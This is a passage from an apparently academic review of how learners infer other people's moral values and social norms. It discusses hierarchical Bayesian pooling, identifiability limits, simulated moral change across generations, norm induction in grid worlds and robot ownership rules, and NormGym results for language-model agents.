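More observations reduce the harm from pooling, but slowly. The schoolmaster's own data would get a weight of 0.9 only after 144 observations. With 80 observations, the expected squared error in his case is 0.10, compared with 0.05 without pooling.

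One reply is that the girl should learn the group variance instead of fixing it, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did in their simulations. This works if the village is diverse. With a group variance of 1, the schoolmaster's own data would get a weight of 2/3 and her error about him would be 0.47, slightly lower than without pooling. But one dissenter hardly changes the variance of a uniform village. If he joins a hundred villagers with a variance of 0.25, the variance rises to about 0.27 and the weight on his own data rises from 0.33 to 0.35.

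Allowing subgroups improves the estimate of a dissenter's views when other people share them. If the schoolmaster is one of a handful of Quakers with a norm of their own near 4.5, the girl can pool his data with theirs. With only five members, eight observations of each and no other knowledge of their norm, the expected squared error for a typical member is 0.23, less than half of what it would be without pooling. But she has to know who the Quakers are or work it out from their behaviour, and subgroups don't improve her estimate for a man who agrees with nobody.

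The prior could also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would make very unusual people rare rather than almost impossible. The normal prior removes two thirds of a person's distance from the norm, however large that distance is. With a Cauchy prior, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the pull toward the norm weakens for people far from it. If a person's eight readings average 3, the normal prior gives an estimate of 5.0, and a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.5 gives a most probable value of about 3.4. For an average of 4.5, both give 5.5, so the heavier tails don't help a moderate dissenter.

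None of the three remedies works for everyone, and the best one depends on how moral opinions are distributed. If opinions cluster, subgroups are the natural choice.

### Choices that never affect outsiders

Pooling errors shrink with more data, but some other errors do not. A set of weights is *identifiable* if, in principle, enough data would let a learner tell it apart from every other set.

Suppose the girl grows up in a fishing village where everyone belongs to the same in-group, and every choice she sees affects only villagers. She considers two theories about a neighbour who is not related to the people he helps. Both give self a weight of 0.3. The parochial theory gives in-group 0.6 and all people 0.1, while the universalist theory gives in-group 0.1 and all people 0.6. A fellow villager gets the in-group and all-people weights, which sum to 0.7 under either theory. An outsider gets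 only the all-people weight, which is 0.1 under the parochial theory and 0.6 under the universalist one.

The two theories give the same probability to every choice the girl sees, so each choice multiplies the odds between them by one. After ten thousand choices, her odds are unchanged. Any other pair of positive weights that add up to 0.7 would fit equally well. Only her prior determines whose interests she thinks the neighbour takes into account. Two children with different priors could watch the same village for years and reach opposite conclusions about how its people would treat a shipwrecked sailor.

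Adding more villagers does not help if none of their choices affect outsiders either, because the estimated group norm then also lacks information about how outsiders are treated. But if one villager trades at a port, her dealings with foreigners are evidence about the norm, and through the norm about everybody else. Pooling then gives the girl information she could not get by watching only the neighbour, however long she watched.

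Learners in the 2017 simulations mostly watched their own kin and in-group, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note makes learning harder. But watching only one's own group would not by itself create the ambiguity, which depends on whether any of the observed choices affect people outside the group.

This is a problem for the claim that structure helps a learner generalise to new kinds of situation. The structure lets the girl make a prediction about the sailor, but that prediction may just be her prior.

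### Caring more or choosing more consistently

A learner can also confuse how much someone cares with how consistently they choose (β). Since choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, doubling every utility and halving β leaves them unchanged. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues remove some of this ambiguity by making the weights add up to one and fixing β, but the ambiguity returns if β is unknown and the learner sees only choices between other people.

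One aunt holds theory K from the earlier example (self 0.2, kin 0.6, all people 0.2) and chooses rather erratically, with β at 0.5. A second aunt gives self 0.8, kin 0.15 and all people 0.05, and chooses more consistently, with β at 2. When the choice is between a relative and a stranger, the second aunt's utilities are a quarter as large but her β is four times as large, so both aunts choose with the same probabilities. They differ greatly when their own welfare is at stake. If asked to give up 5 units so that a relative gains 10, the first agrees with probability 0.94 and the second with probability 0.01.

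Computer scientists have the same difficulty when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as fixed, so they model every departure from a person's values as uniform random noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that if attention varies from one comparison to the next, a 50–50 split may mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much better but people failed to notice. The choices determine only the product of attention and the difference in value.

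In one of Xing's examples, people compare three items, of which A is the best and C the worst. They attend ten times more closely when comparing B with C than when comparing A with C. In every pair, most people prefer the better item, but B beats C by a wide margin while A beats C only narrowly, so the standard method ranks B above A. More data of the same kind would not correct this. In real data on a perceptual task, Xing found that the sensitivity of people's choices to the true difference varied sixfold, so a single β for everybody is a poor assumption.

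A partial remedy is to infer β along with the weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, and averages over the possible decision-making parameters when it reports the preferences. The two kinds of parameter still trade off against each other, but the learner gets a range for the preferences that reflects this uncertainty instead of a falsely precise value. Other evidence can narrow that range. Xing found that response times carry information that single choices do not about the size of the difference between two options.

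An agent's values are easier to infer when its choices are somewhat inconsistent. If the aunt always helps her nephew gain 10 rather than helping a stranger gain 15, the girl learns only that her aunt prefers the first option. If the aunt does so 88% of the time, and the girl knows her aunt's β, she can work out how strong the preference is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. If an observer knows only that an agent gradually learns to act well, the agent's behaviour reveals its favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how it ranks the rest.

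Even a systematic bias can be informative if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, but an over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which one it prefers.

Choices depend on beliefs as well as values and noise. The aunt may have helped her nephew because she thought somebody else would look after the stranger. Economists established in the 1990s that choices alone are not enough to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once, a result that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews. Even when beliefs and patience are known, ten situations with three options each involve 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities, so the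 analyst has to assume ten of the rewards before calculating the others. Sometimes the rewards are obvious, as when a player who is serving wants to win the game, and the analyst can infer beliefs instead.

### Inferring the values of an agent of unknown rationality

So far the learner has known the general form of the link between values and choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she could infer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function representing what the person wants, and p is a "planner" that turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows how the person would behave in every situation, and has to work out which p and R produced that behaviour.

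For any behaviour and any reward function R, some planner maps R to that behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. One such planner ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. An aunt who spends her life caring for her nephew might love him, or she might hate him and be so bad at planning how to harm him that she helps him instead. Watching her in more situations would not settle this, because the result holds even if the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

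The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair could be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just carries out the observed behaviour.
- The person wants only to do exactly what she does, and does it.
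- The person wants not to do what she does, and the planner always picks the worst option.

Each pair of planner and reward function takes little more to describe than the behaviour does. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair gives another of nearly the same length, so simplicity can hardly distinguish someone who loves a thing and pursues it competently from someone who hates it and acts on that hatred with perfect incompetence. This matters in practice because, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst one available.

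The paper's stronger claim, that a sensible account of human values is *more* complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. The paper supports it by arguing that human biases are intricate, people disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple way to separate values from mistakes. These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but not that a shorter description of human behaviour exists. One could argue similarly against physics, where a "law" that merely lists every event in history fits as well as the real laws, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. If human behaviour arises from something like values and a planner, the sensible pair might be close to the shortest description. Even then, the reversed pair would be nearly as short, and that result does not depend on the conjecture.

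A more constructive reply is to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must already share some of these, since people often agree about what others want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a few in simulated navigation tasks. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that she is close to rational or that the learner knows what she wanted in some of the tasks. Learning the person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the researchers had to represent the planner with a neural network, and the losses from that network's inaccuracy far outweighed the gains.

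Assuming only that people plan consistently is not enough to identify their values, because somebody could consistently do the opposite of what she wants. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds the same symmetry in learning from several experts, some of whom may deliberately reverse their answers. Reversing both the inferred values and the trust in every expert leaves the fit unchanged. In practice, the algorithm can settle on the correct solution if most experts are reliable, but this depends on how training starts and does not follow from the data.

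The 2017 moral model contains strong normative assumptions of this kind. Its β is positive, so people tend to do what they value, and its weights are never negative, so the hateful but incompetent aunt is not among the hypotheses. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but the girl did not learn them from behaviour, and on Armstrong and Mindermann's argument she could not have. This limits the blessing of abstraction, because a learner can acquire a group norm by watching people only if she already has some idea of how values lead to actions.

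### When the true morality lies outside the model

If all of a learner's hypotheses are false, more evidence makes her increasingly certain of the one that gives the highest average log probability to the choices she sees.

Suppose the aunt helps whoever asks first, but the girl considers only two theories: K, which puts family first, and I, which is impartial. At the earlier stakes, the probability that the aunt helps the nephew is 0.88 under K and 0.27 under I. The girl watches twenty such choices. If the nephew asked first in fourteen of them, she ends up favouring K by about 300 to one. If he asked first in only ten, she favours I by more than 500 to one. The aunt follows the same rule in both cases, so the girl's near-certain conclusion about her aunt's values depends on how often the nephew asked first.

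The girl can protect herself by checking whether her favoured theory predicts the data well, not just better than its rivals. Someone who held K would help the stranger six or more times in only about one in forty runs of twenty. That should make her suspicious, but she still would not know which principle is missing.

The form of the model can be wrong even if the list of principles is complete. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that moral judgment is often more complex than a weighted sum. For example, someone deciding who should get a kidney may care more about a patient's dependants if the patient is young.

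Mistakes about how people decide can be just as damaging. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learning algorithm that models this as a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. Some errors are harmless, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions under which several common models of behaviour can tolerate them. It also concludes that nobody will ever fully eliminate ambiguity and misspecification in practice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. That seems right for morality, which is a very broad domain.

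### Choosing the questions

A learner who can ask questions does not have to wait for a revealing choice. The best question is one to which her remaining hypotheses predict different answers. In the fishing village, the girl could ask her neighbour whether he would help a fellow villager gain 10 units or help someone else. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that she starts with even odds between the two theories, so she would need one bit of information to decide between them with certainty.

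| The alternative | He helps the villager, if parochial | He helps the villager, if universalist | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another villager gains 15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 bits |
| An outsider gains 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.09 bits |
| An outsider gains 30 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.55 bits |
| An outsider gains 200 | 0.01 | Less than 0.01 | 0.01 bits |

A question about an outsider is useful only if the stakes are right. If the outsider could gain 200, almost anyone would help him, so the answer would reveal very little. With 30 at stake, a single answer can help the girl tell the theories apart, which ten thousand observations of village life could not do. Her belief in the parochial theory rises from 0.50 to 0.97 if the neighbour chooses the villager and falls to 0.17 if he chooses the outsider.

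This advantage depends on having the right hypotheses, because the question that best separates two wrong theories may not reveal that both are wrong. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features, and tested algorithms that chose their questions against one that asked at random. When the people applied fixed weights but made random errors, a Bayesian algorithm that chose its questions did better, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, choosing questions brought almost no benefit. The advantage also shrank or disappeared when the simulated people used if-then rules or information that the algorithm lacked.

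People's moral views can also change during the questioning. In simulations with five features, the Bayesian algorithm recovered from a complete change of weights within about 20 questions. With ten features, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it was still using outdated answers. In a study of kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days. Many changed the weights they gave to patients' features between sessions, and on certain repeated questions 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice.

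Xing points out that choosing better comparisons is no substitute for attention. The number of answers needed to tell which of two options someone values more grows as the inverse square of their attention, so halving attention quadruples the number.

Sometimes a learner cannot tell two explanations of a person's choices apart by watching, and has to change what happens to that person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results and may misperceive those results. If he mistakes 40% of failures for successes, an option that works half the time looks to him as if it works 70% of the time. His choices alone cannot distinguish him from an unbiased person whose option really works 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only those choices can do no better than guess which he is.

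The researchers show that intervention can help detect confirmation bias, where a person discounts bad news about options he already believes in. The observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will abandon it, while a strongly biased one will carry on. The test can fail to detect a fixed bias that does not depend on beliefs. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure would react to the string of failures in the same way as an unbiased person.

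In moral life, such a test might mean making a man's favourite charity fail repeatedly to see whether he keeps giving. Few learners could arrange this, and it would usually be wrong to do so.

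## Simulated societies and artificial agents

In the worked examples so far, the girl had only two theories to choose between and knew how consistently her neighbours choose. A real child would have to work out everyone's weights, the norms of their groups and their hidden friendships at the same time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether this is possible by building an artificial society and having simulated learners watch it.

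### Recovering the values of twenty people

The society has 20 people in two groups of ten. Everyone has one relative, some pairs are friends, and most people put a lot of weight on kin and in-group members. The learner sees two kinds of choice. In the first, someone decides whether to lose A units of welfare so that another person gains A + B. In the second, someone decides whether one person gains A or another gains A + B. A and B vary randomly with an average of 10, but in about half of the choices between two other people B is zero, so both would gain the same amount. No two decisions are alike, so the learner could not rely on memorised answers.

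The simulated people choose very consistently (β is 5), so each choice amounts almost to an inequality between welfare weights. If a woman refuses to give up 10 so that a stranger gains 20, the learner can infer that she gives her own welfare more than twice the weight of the stranger's. After enough such choices, only a narrow range of weights fits.

The learner mostly watches her relative and her own group, as a child would. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show her estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices. She soon estimates the weights of her relative and her in-group well, but her estimates for the ten outsiders remain very uncertain. She quickly infers who belongs to the wider cooperative community (indirect reciprocity). She learns friendships (direct reciprocity) more slowly and with more mistakes, because they are rare and each involves only two people.

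It is hard to tell how good the estimates are, because the researchers present them as heat maps and describe them in words, without measuring the error. They also did not run the same learner without the group level, so the simulation shows that the whole model can recover people's weights but not how much pooling contributed. Pooling may have contributed little, because the simulations set the variance of members around their group norm to 1 for every principle. That is a very loose constraint unless the norm was on a much larger scale than the final weights, which run from 0 to 1.

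In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) develop agents that infer another agent's mental states when deciding whether to reciprocate.

### How sparse are 500 observations?

The smallest number of observed choices for which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show results is 500, although they write that even a few observations let the learner approximate other people's theories. Spread evenly over 20 people, 500 choices come to 25 each. A child who noticed one such choice a day would need 16 months to see 500 and five and a half years to see 2,000. Seeing that many is plausible over a childhood, but it is far more than a handful of examples.

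The data look sparser when compared with the number of unknowns the learner has to infer. Each person's six weights add up to one, so there are five free weights per person and 100 in total. That gives her five observed choices for each unknown. Without the principles, she would have 380 unknowns and little more than one choice for each.

Friendships are harder to infer because there are 190 possible pairs. If the 500 choices were split evenly between the two kinds and the learner saw everyone equally often, about four choices would give evidence about each pair. But she mostly watches her own group, so she will see far fewer for most pairs of outsiders.

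The observations are also much less noisy than real behaviour. A learner would need many more choices to estimate anyone's weights precisely if β were 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

Children also learn from what adults tell them. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a Bayesian learner that treats advice as evidence about how the world works and combines it with its own experience. In simulations and in experiments with people, advice sped up learning and helped knowledge pass from one generation to the next. The tasks did not involve morality, but a similar learner could presumably infer moral theories from fewer than 500 observations.

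### How learners set their own values

Once the learner has estimated other people's weights, she has to choose her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two mechanisms.

*External alignment* moves the learner towards the values of the people she values. She chooses the weights w that maximise

U(w) = −Σᵢ αᵢ × Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

where αᵢ is how much she currently values person i, and wᵢₚ is her estimate of the weight that person i gives to principle p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

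wₚ = Σᵢ αᵢ × wᵢₚ / Σᵢ αᵢ

which is an average of other people's weights, with more influence for those she values more. But her new weights change how much she values people, so she has to repeat the calculation until it settles.

Suppose that in-group loyalty is the only principle in the girl's village apart from self-interest. Her mother gives it a weight of 0.7, and the nine other villagers give it 0.3. The girl starts with no principles, only an attachment to her mother of strength φ = 1, so she copies her mother's 0.7. She now values the other nine too, and averaging in their views lowers her weight to 0.39. Because she then cares less about them, their influence weakens slightly, and she settles at 0.41. She would settle at 0.62, close to her mother, if φ were 20, and at 0.35, almost exactly the village average, if φ were 0.1. The full simulations with 20 learners and 20 caregivers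 show the same pattern.

Learners can also be attached to someone other than a parent. When they were attached to a saintly figure who valued everyone impartially as well as to their caregivers, their values ended up between those of the caregivers and the saint. A strong enough attachment to the saint made them adopt the saint's values almost entirely. Attachment to a demagogue could narrow people's values in the same way.

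One weakness of this step is that learners treat their best guesses about other people's weights as certain. The girl barely knows what outsiders value, but if she comes to care about one of them, her guess about his values influences her as much as a well-founded estimate would.

An average can never lie outside the range of the things averaged. External alignment can therefore spread a moral outlook but cannot produce one more impartial than any that already exists. *Internal alignment* is meant to fill this gap by revising the learner's principles to fit her feelings about particular people. She maximises

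U(w) = −Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ wₚ × fₚ(i)]²

where fₚ(i) is 1 if principle p applies to her relationship with person i. The term αᵢ is how much she actually values that person, feelings included, and the sum over principles is how much her principles alone would have her value that person. She looks for principles that bring the two as close together as possible, much as a statistician fits a line to data.

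Suppose the girl gives weights of 0.4 to self, 0.5 to in-group and 0.1 to all people. She then values each of nine fellow villagers at 0.6 and each of ten outsiders at 0.1. She befriends one of the outsiders, a shipwrecked sailor, and her affection adds 0.5 to his value, which raises the outsiders' average to 0.15. The principles that fit best now give 0.15 to all people and 0.45 to in-group, so her friendship with the sailor also raises the value she places on the nine outsiders she has never met. If she repeats the adjustment while the friendship lasts, the weight on all people keeps rising, because her affection always adds to the value her principles give him.

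When a learner becomes attached to someone, the principle that gains weight depends on their relationship. In the simulations, attachment to an in-group member shifted a learner from the kin principle to the in-group principle. Attachment to an outsider who belonged to the cooperative community raised the weight on indirect reciprocity. If the outsider did not belong to that community (a "sinner" in the researchers' terms), only the all-people principle covered him, so its weight rose.

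Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. In their model, he can resolve the conflict only by becoming more impartial. A real father could also extend his in-group to his child and nobody else, or come to care less about the child.

### Moral change over generations

The researchers simulate history by letting each generation of learners watch the previous one, infer its weights and set their own. The society starts out parochial, and in each generation some learners become attached to someone other than their caregiver.

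When learners form these attachments at random, about half of them are to outsiders. If 5% of learners form one, the society becomes only slightly more impartial. At 15%, it shifts completely to impartial principles, but over many generations. At 25%, impartial principles predominate after three generations. In a society of 20, these percentages are one, three and five learners, so two extra attachments per generation are enough to turn a slight change into a complete shift.

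Change is much slower when people mostly form attachments to those they already meet, who tend to belong to their own group. At 5% the society barely changes, and at 25% impartial principles overtake parochial ones only after about ten generations.

If the researchers switch off internal alignment, little changes at any of these rates, because a weight on the in-group is a weight on one's own group, whichever that is. If the girl loves a clannish sailor and copies his values, she comes to favor her own village, not his ship. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add that many people live with this kind of inconsistency. For example, a man may love his wife and still think women should have fewer rights.

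Saints, or impartial exemplars, have a different effect. Values shifted more when an exemplar influenced three quarters of a parochial generation than when it influenced only a quarter. The shift persisted after the exemplar's death, but it kept growing only if later generations were still attached to the exemplar, as they might be through stories and rituals.

The researchers also tried to reverse the process by starting with an impartial society and giving learners new attachments mostly within their own group. The society stayed impartial. They call this a "moral ratchet" and explain it by saying that someone who values everybody already values her in-group, so the new attachments create no inconsistency.

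That explanation doesn't quite follow from their formula. Suppose a learner gives self 0.4 and all people 0.6, and her affection adds 0.4 to the value of one of nine fellow villagers. The villagers' average value rises to about 0.64 while the outsiders' stays at 0.6, so the best fit puts a weight of about 0.04 on in-group, a small push towards parochialism. The push would vanish only if her principles already gave everyone the maximum value. Perhaps external alignment kept the simulated society impartial, since everyone around the learner already was. If so, the ratchet depends on the people around each learner and is less secure than it sounds.

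The ratchet also applies only to affection. In another simulation, a learner with impartial values came to hate one person. She moved towards in-group loyalty if that person was an outsider in the cooperative community, and ended up valuing mainly kin and friends if the person belonged to her own group.

These simulations describe what would follow if people revised their values in these two ways. The researchers set the attachments by hand and did not fit the model to any historical change in attitudes. They also do not address what would happen with groups of unequal size, or to the child of a parent who holds a minority view.

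### Telling a norm from a preference

So far the learner has inferred how much people care about each other. But much of what a child has to learn is rules, such as returning your tray after a meal. A *social norm* here is a rule that everyone in some setting is supposed to follow, unlike a group norm, which is the average of a group's weights.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) starts from the idea that desires belong to individuals while norms apply to everybody in the setting. If a man returns his tray in a foreign cafeteria, he may be tidy or there may be a rule. Suppose 80% of people return their trays where there is a rule and 30% do where there is none. Starting from even odds, seeing one man return his tray raises the probability of a rule to 0.73. If each person always does the same thing, watching him do it twice more adds nothing, but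 seeing two other people return their trays would raise the probability to 0.95.

If a fourth person leaves his tray, the probability that there is a rule falls to 0.84. If a bystander then scolds him, and scolding is six times as likely when there is a rule, the probability rises to 0.97. A learner can therefore learn more from punishment and blame than from compliance.

The 2019 paper tested this account on about 200 Americans instead of simulated agents. Participants read about a diner with a tray and a pedestrian with a piece of litter, each watched by a bystander who might object. Each scenario had only one candidate norm, which either existed or did not, and the evidence was at most one violation and one reaction. Some participants estimated the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, such as how likely the diner was to return the tray if there was a norm. The researchers compared the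 results of this calculation with other participants' conclusions about whether the norm existed.

The models with both norms and desires matched people's conclusions closely, and better than models with only one of the two. People became less sure of the norm after a violation and more sure again after the bystander objected. The evidence on how people think norms work was less clear. Answers to the direct questions suggested that people think norms affect both what others want and what they do, but in the tray scenario two simpler models matched people's conclusions better than one with both effects. Many participants were also certain of the norm before they had seen anybody act, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people learn a norm from scratch.

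### Learning rules by watching

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) gave simulated agents a much larger space of rules. The agents live in a grid world and eat apples, which grow back more slowly if agents pick a patch bare or let the nearby river get dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

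A learner in this world considers 68 possible norms. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a cell with apples on somebody else's land. Others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. Many differ only in a threshold, and some are pointless, such as never moving while facing north. The learner gives each norm a prior probability of 0.05 and updates that probability by Bayes' rule whenever another agent acts.

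The learner computes the likelihood by working out how an agent would plan if that norm were in force. In a simplified version, an agent can take an apple worth 1 unit from a neighbour's land or leave it. With β set to 1, the agent leaves the apple with probability 0.27 if there is no rule against taking it, and with probability 0.5 if there is a rule with a penalty of 1 unit. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.86, and ten in a row raise the learner's belief in it from 0.05 to 0.96.

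Sixty-eight norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, far too many to compare. Oldenburg and Tan therefore have the learner update its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one in force. The learner also assumes that all other agents already know the norms, so it doesn't have to infer what each of them believes.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The table gives averages over 13 runs. A norm counts as learned once the learner's belief in it reaches 0.95.

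| Norms in force | Share of these norms learned | Share of learned norms that were in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, the learner typically found about four of them, but it also inferred roughly nine that were not in force. The share of learned norms that were in force fell with more observation, from 47% after 75 steps to 32% by the end.

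Many of these extra norms are near-copies of real ones. Someone who won't take apples from patches with fewer than three neighbours won't take them from patches with fewer than two either, so the evidence supports both rules. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could drop one rule because the other explains the behaviour by itself, but a learner that updates each norm separately cannot. Mistakes like this are fairly harmless, but others are worse. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone do so, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

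The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the grid to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps the learner's average belief in this duty was only 0.4, because it mistook a rule that is hard to follow for one that does not exist. People rarely make this mistake about New Year's resolutions, for example, which are also hard to keep.

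Oldenburg and Tan contrast their learner's 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learning needs when agents learn norms by trial and error. They took the figure of millions from other people's work and did not run a reinforcement learner in their own simulated world. Some of the difference also comes from their learner's head start, since it began with a good model of how the world works and a short list of possible norms that included the right ones.

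Agents who followed the norms collected more apples and kept the fields fertile, mostly because somebody cleaned the river. A prohibition on overpicking survived as novices replaced agents who died, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a novice might have a single agent to learn from, and agents who were unsure of an obligation tended to abandon it halfway.

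Three agents who started without any norms eventually agreed on some by trying out rules and treating each other's behaviour as evidence for them. Many of these rules were silly, such as "Don't move if you're facing east", which emerged in about 6 of 13 runs. (The paper prints the figure as 0.46%, but with 13 runs it must mean the fraction 0.46.) Since the agents minded breaking any rule they believed in, a pointless rule could persist once it caught on.

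*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the assumption of shared norms to simulated healthcare. Its agents look for behaviour that does not seem to benefit whoever does it, and also adjust their belief in a norm according to how well it works. That adjustment may be sensible in a hospital, but it confuses whether a norm is in force with whether it does any good. A norm can be in force without doing any good, as in the case of the agents who would not move east.

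### Robots and other people's property

In earlier work, *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that lets a robot learn rules about ownership. If somebody tells the robot, "Don't, that's Casey's!" as it reaches for a mug, it can infer that it isn't allowed to pick up this mug, that the mug belongs to Casey, and that Casey's things might be off limits in general.

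The rules take the form "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone", with conditions on an object's owner, colour or location. In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the system had to infer three such rules after being told what it was allowed to do with particular blocks.

| Blocks it was told about | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
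| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A system that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. The robot got most permissions right with information about only a quarter of the blocks, but the rules it learned often differed considerably from the real ones. Its accuracy on these 20 blocks would therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave in another room.

In a more practical test, the system had to work out which of 20 blocks to clear away and which to leave alone, and someone corrected each mistake. It made about six mistakes whether it was collecting the blocks or throwing them away. Without learning, it would have made about nine when collecting them and fifteen when throwing them away.

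This system uses Bayes' rule only to infer owners. If it has a rule against throwing away owned objects and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it infers that the cup probably belongs to somebody. It finds the rules by an ordinary search, which it runs only when more than 10% of its instructions conflict with the rules it already has. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer rules and owners together but had no principled prior over rules. Oldenburg and Tan's later simulations do have a prior over rules, but it is 0.05 for every rule on the list.

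Recent robotics work has focused more on who owns what than on the rules that follow from ownership. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that remembers who handled which object and counts drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than standing near it. When asked, the robot answers that the mug belongs to a particular person, is shared, or has no known owner. In *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), a robot asks questions when it is uncertain who owns an object.

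### Learners that already know the right kind of answer

The simulated learners have an advantage that no child has, because their built-in assumptions closely fit what they have to learn. In the 2017 society, people choose by the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them, with weights on the same six principles. Oldenburg and Tan included all the real norms in the learner's list of possible norms and had the experienced agents plan much as the learner expects. Tan and colleagues wrote their three rules in the same vocabulary that the robot uses to search for rules.

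Success under these conditions shows that the choices contain enough information to infer values and that a practical algorithm can extract it. A learner that failed on data generated from its own assumptions could not be expected to recover values from real people's choices. But success is not evidence that people choose in the way the model assumes, or that real norms resemble the listed candidates. The 2019 experiment is a partial exception because it compared the model with human judgments, though only for a single norm that the researchers had named in advance.

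Even small mismatches caused trouble when behaviour had a cause that the learner had not allowed for, as with the farmer who kept failing to pay and the river that never got very dirty. A tougher simulation would have the learner watch people whose morality is not on its list, like the aunt who helps whoever asks first, and then measure how accurate its predictions are in a new kind of situation. None of these three studies did that. The 2017 learner sees only two kinds of decision, and the robot always deals with the same 20 blocks.

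### Learning norms without a list

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learners that have no list of candidate norms. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or post office where six to ten agents share a hidden rule, and has to run an errand without breaking it. The 50 rules cover where people may go, how they may move, how they queue and who gets which seat. They are deliberately arbitrary, so that a language model cannot succeed by remembering ordinary manners. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see.

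The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and then must follow it in new episodes, some in a different building, without further learning. The best language model completed its errand without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is not due to using old or weak models.

The models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving a red cross but learned little from those that other agents received, or from watching agents who followed the rule. Further training barely improved this. Oldenburg and Tan's learner depends on such evidence from other agents, since it never receives a sanction itself. The two results are not directly comparable, because that learner had 68 options to choose from and the language models had to think of the rule themselves. Still, assuming that everyone follows the same rules seems to help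 a lot, because a newcomer can then treat every other agent's mistake as if it were its own.

An agent can also infer a norm without following it. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), language-model agents inferred the norms of several cultures from repeated encounters. Their descriptions resembled the real norms more than chance would predict, and were generally closer for French and Chinese norms than for Japanese and New Zealand ones. But there was a gap between what the agents could infer and how they behaved.

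Learners may not always need to infer rules or values. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated agents that searched for rewards, either alone or by observing an expert, in an environment whose layout could change. The agents had no model of the expert's mind, but simple social learning still gave them a flexible representation of their surroundings that helped them in new conditions. This requires less computation than Bayesian inference, and some moral habits probably spread this way. It should work best when following the expert leads to something the learner already wants. A prohibition usually offers no such reward, and a learner who only copies where others walk cannot tell whether they avoid a path because it is forbidden or because they have no reason to take it.

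## Experiments on inferring what and whom a rule covers

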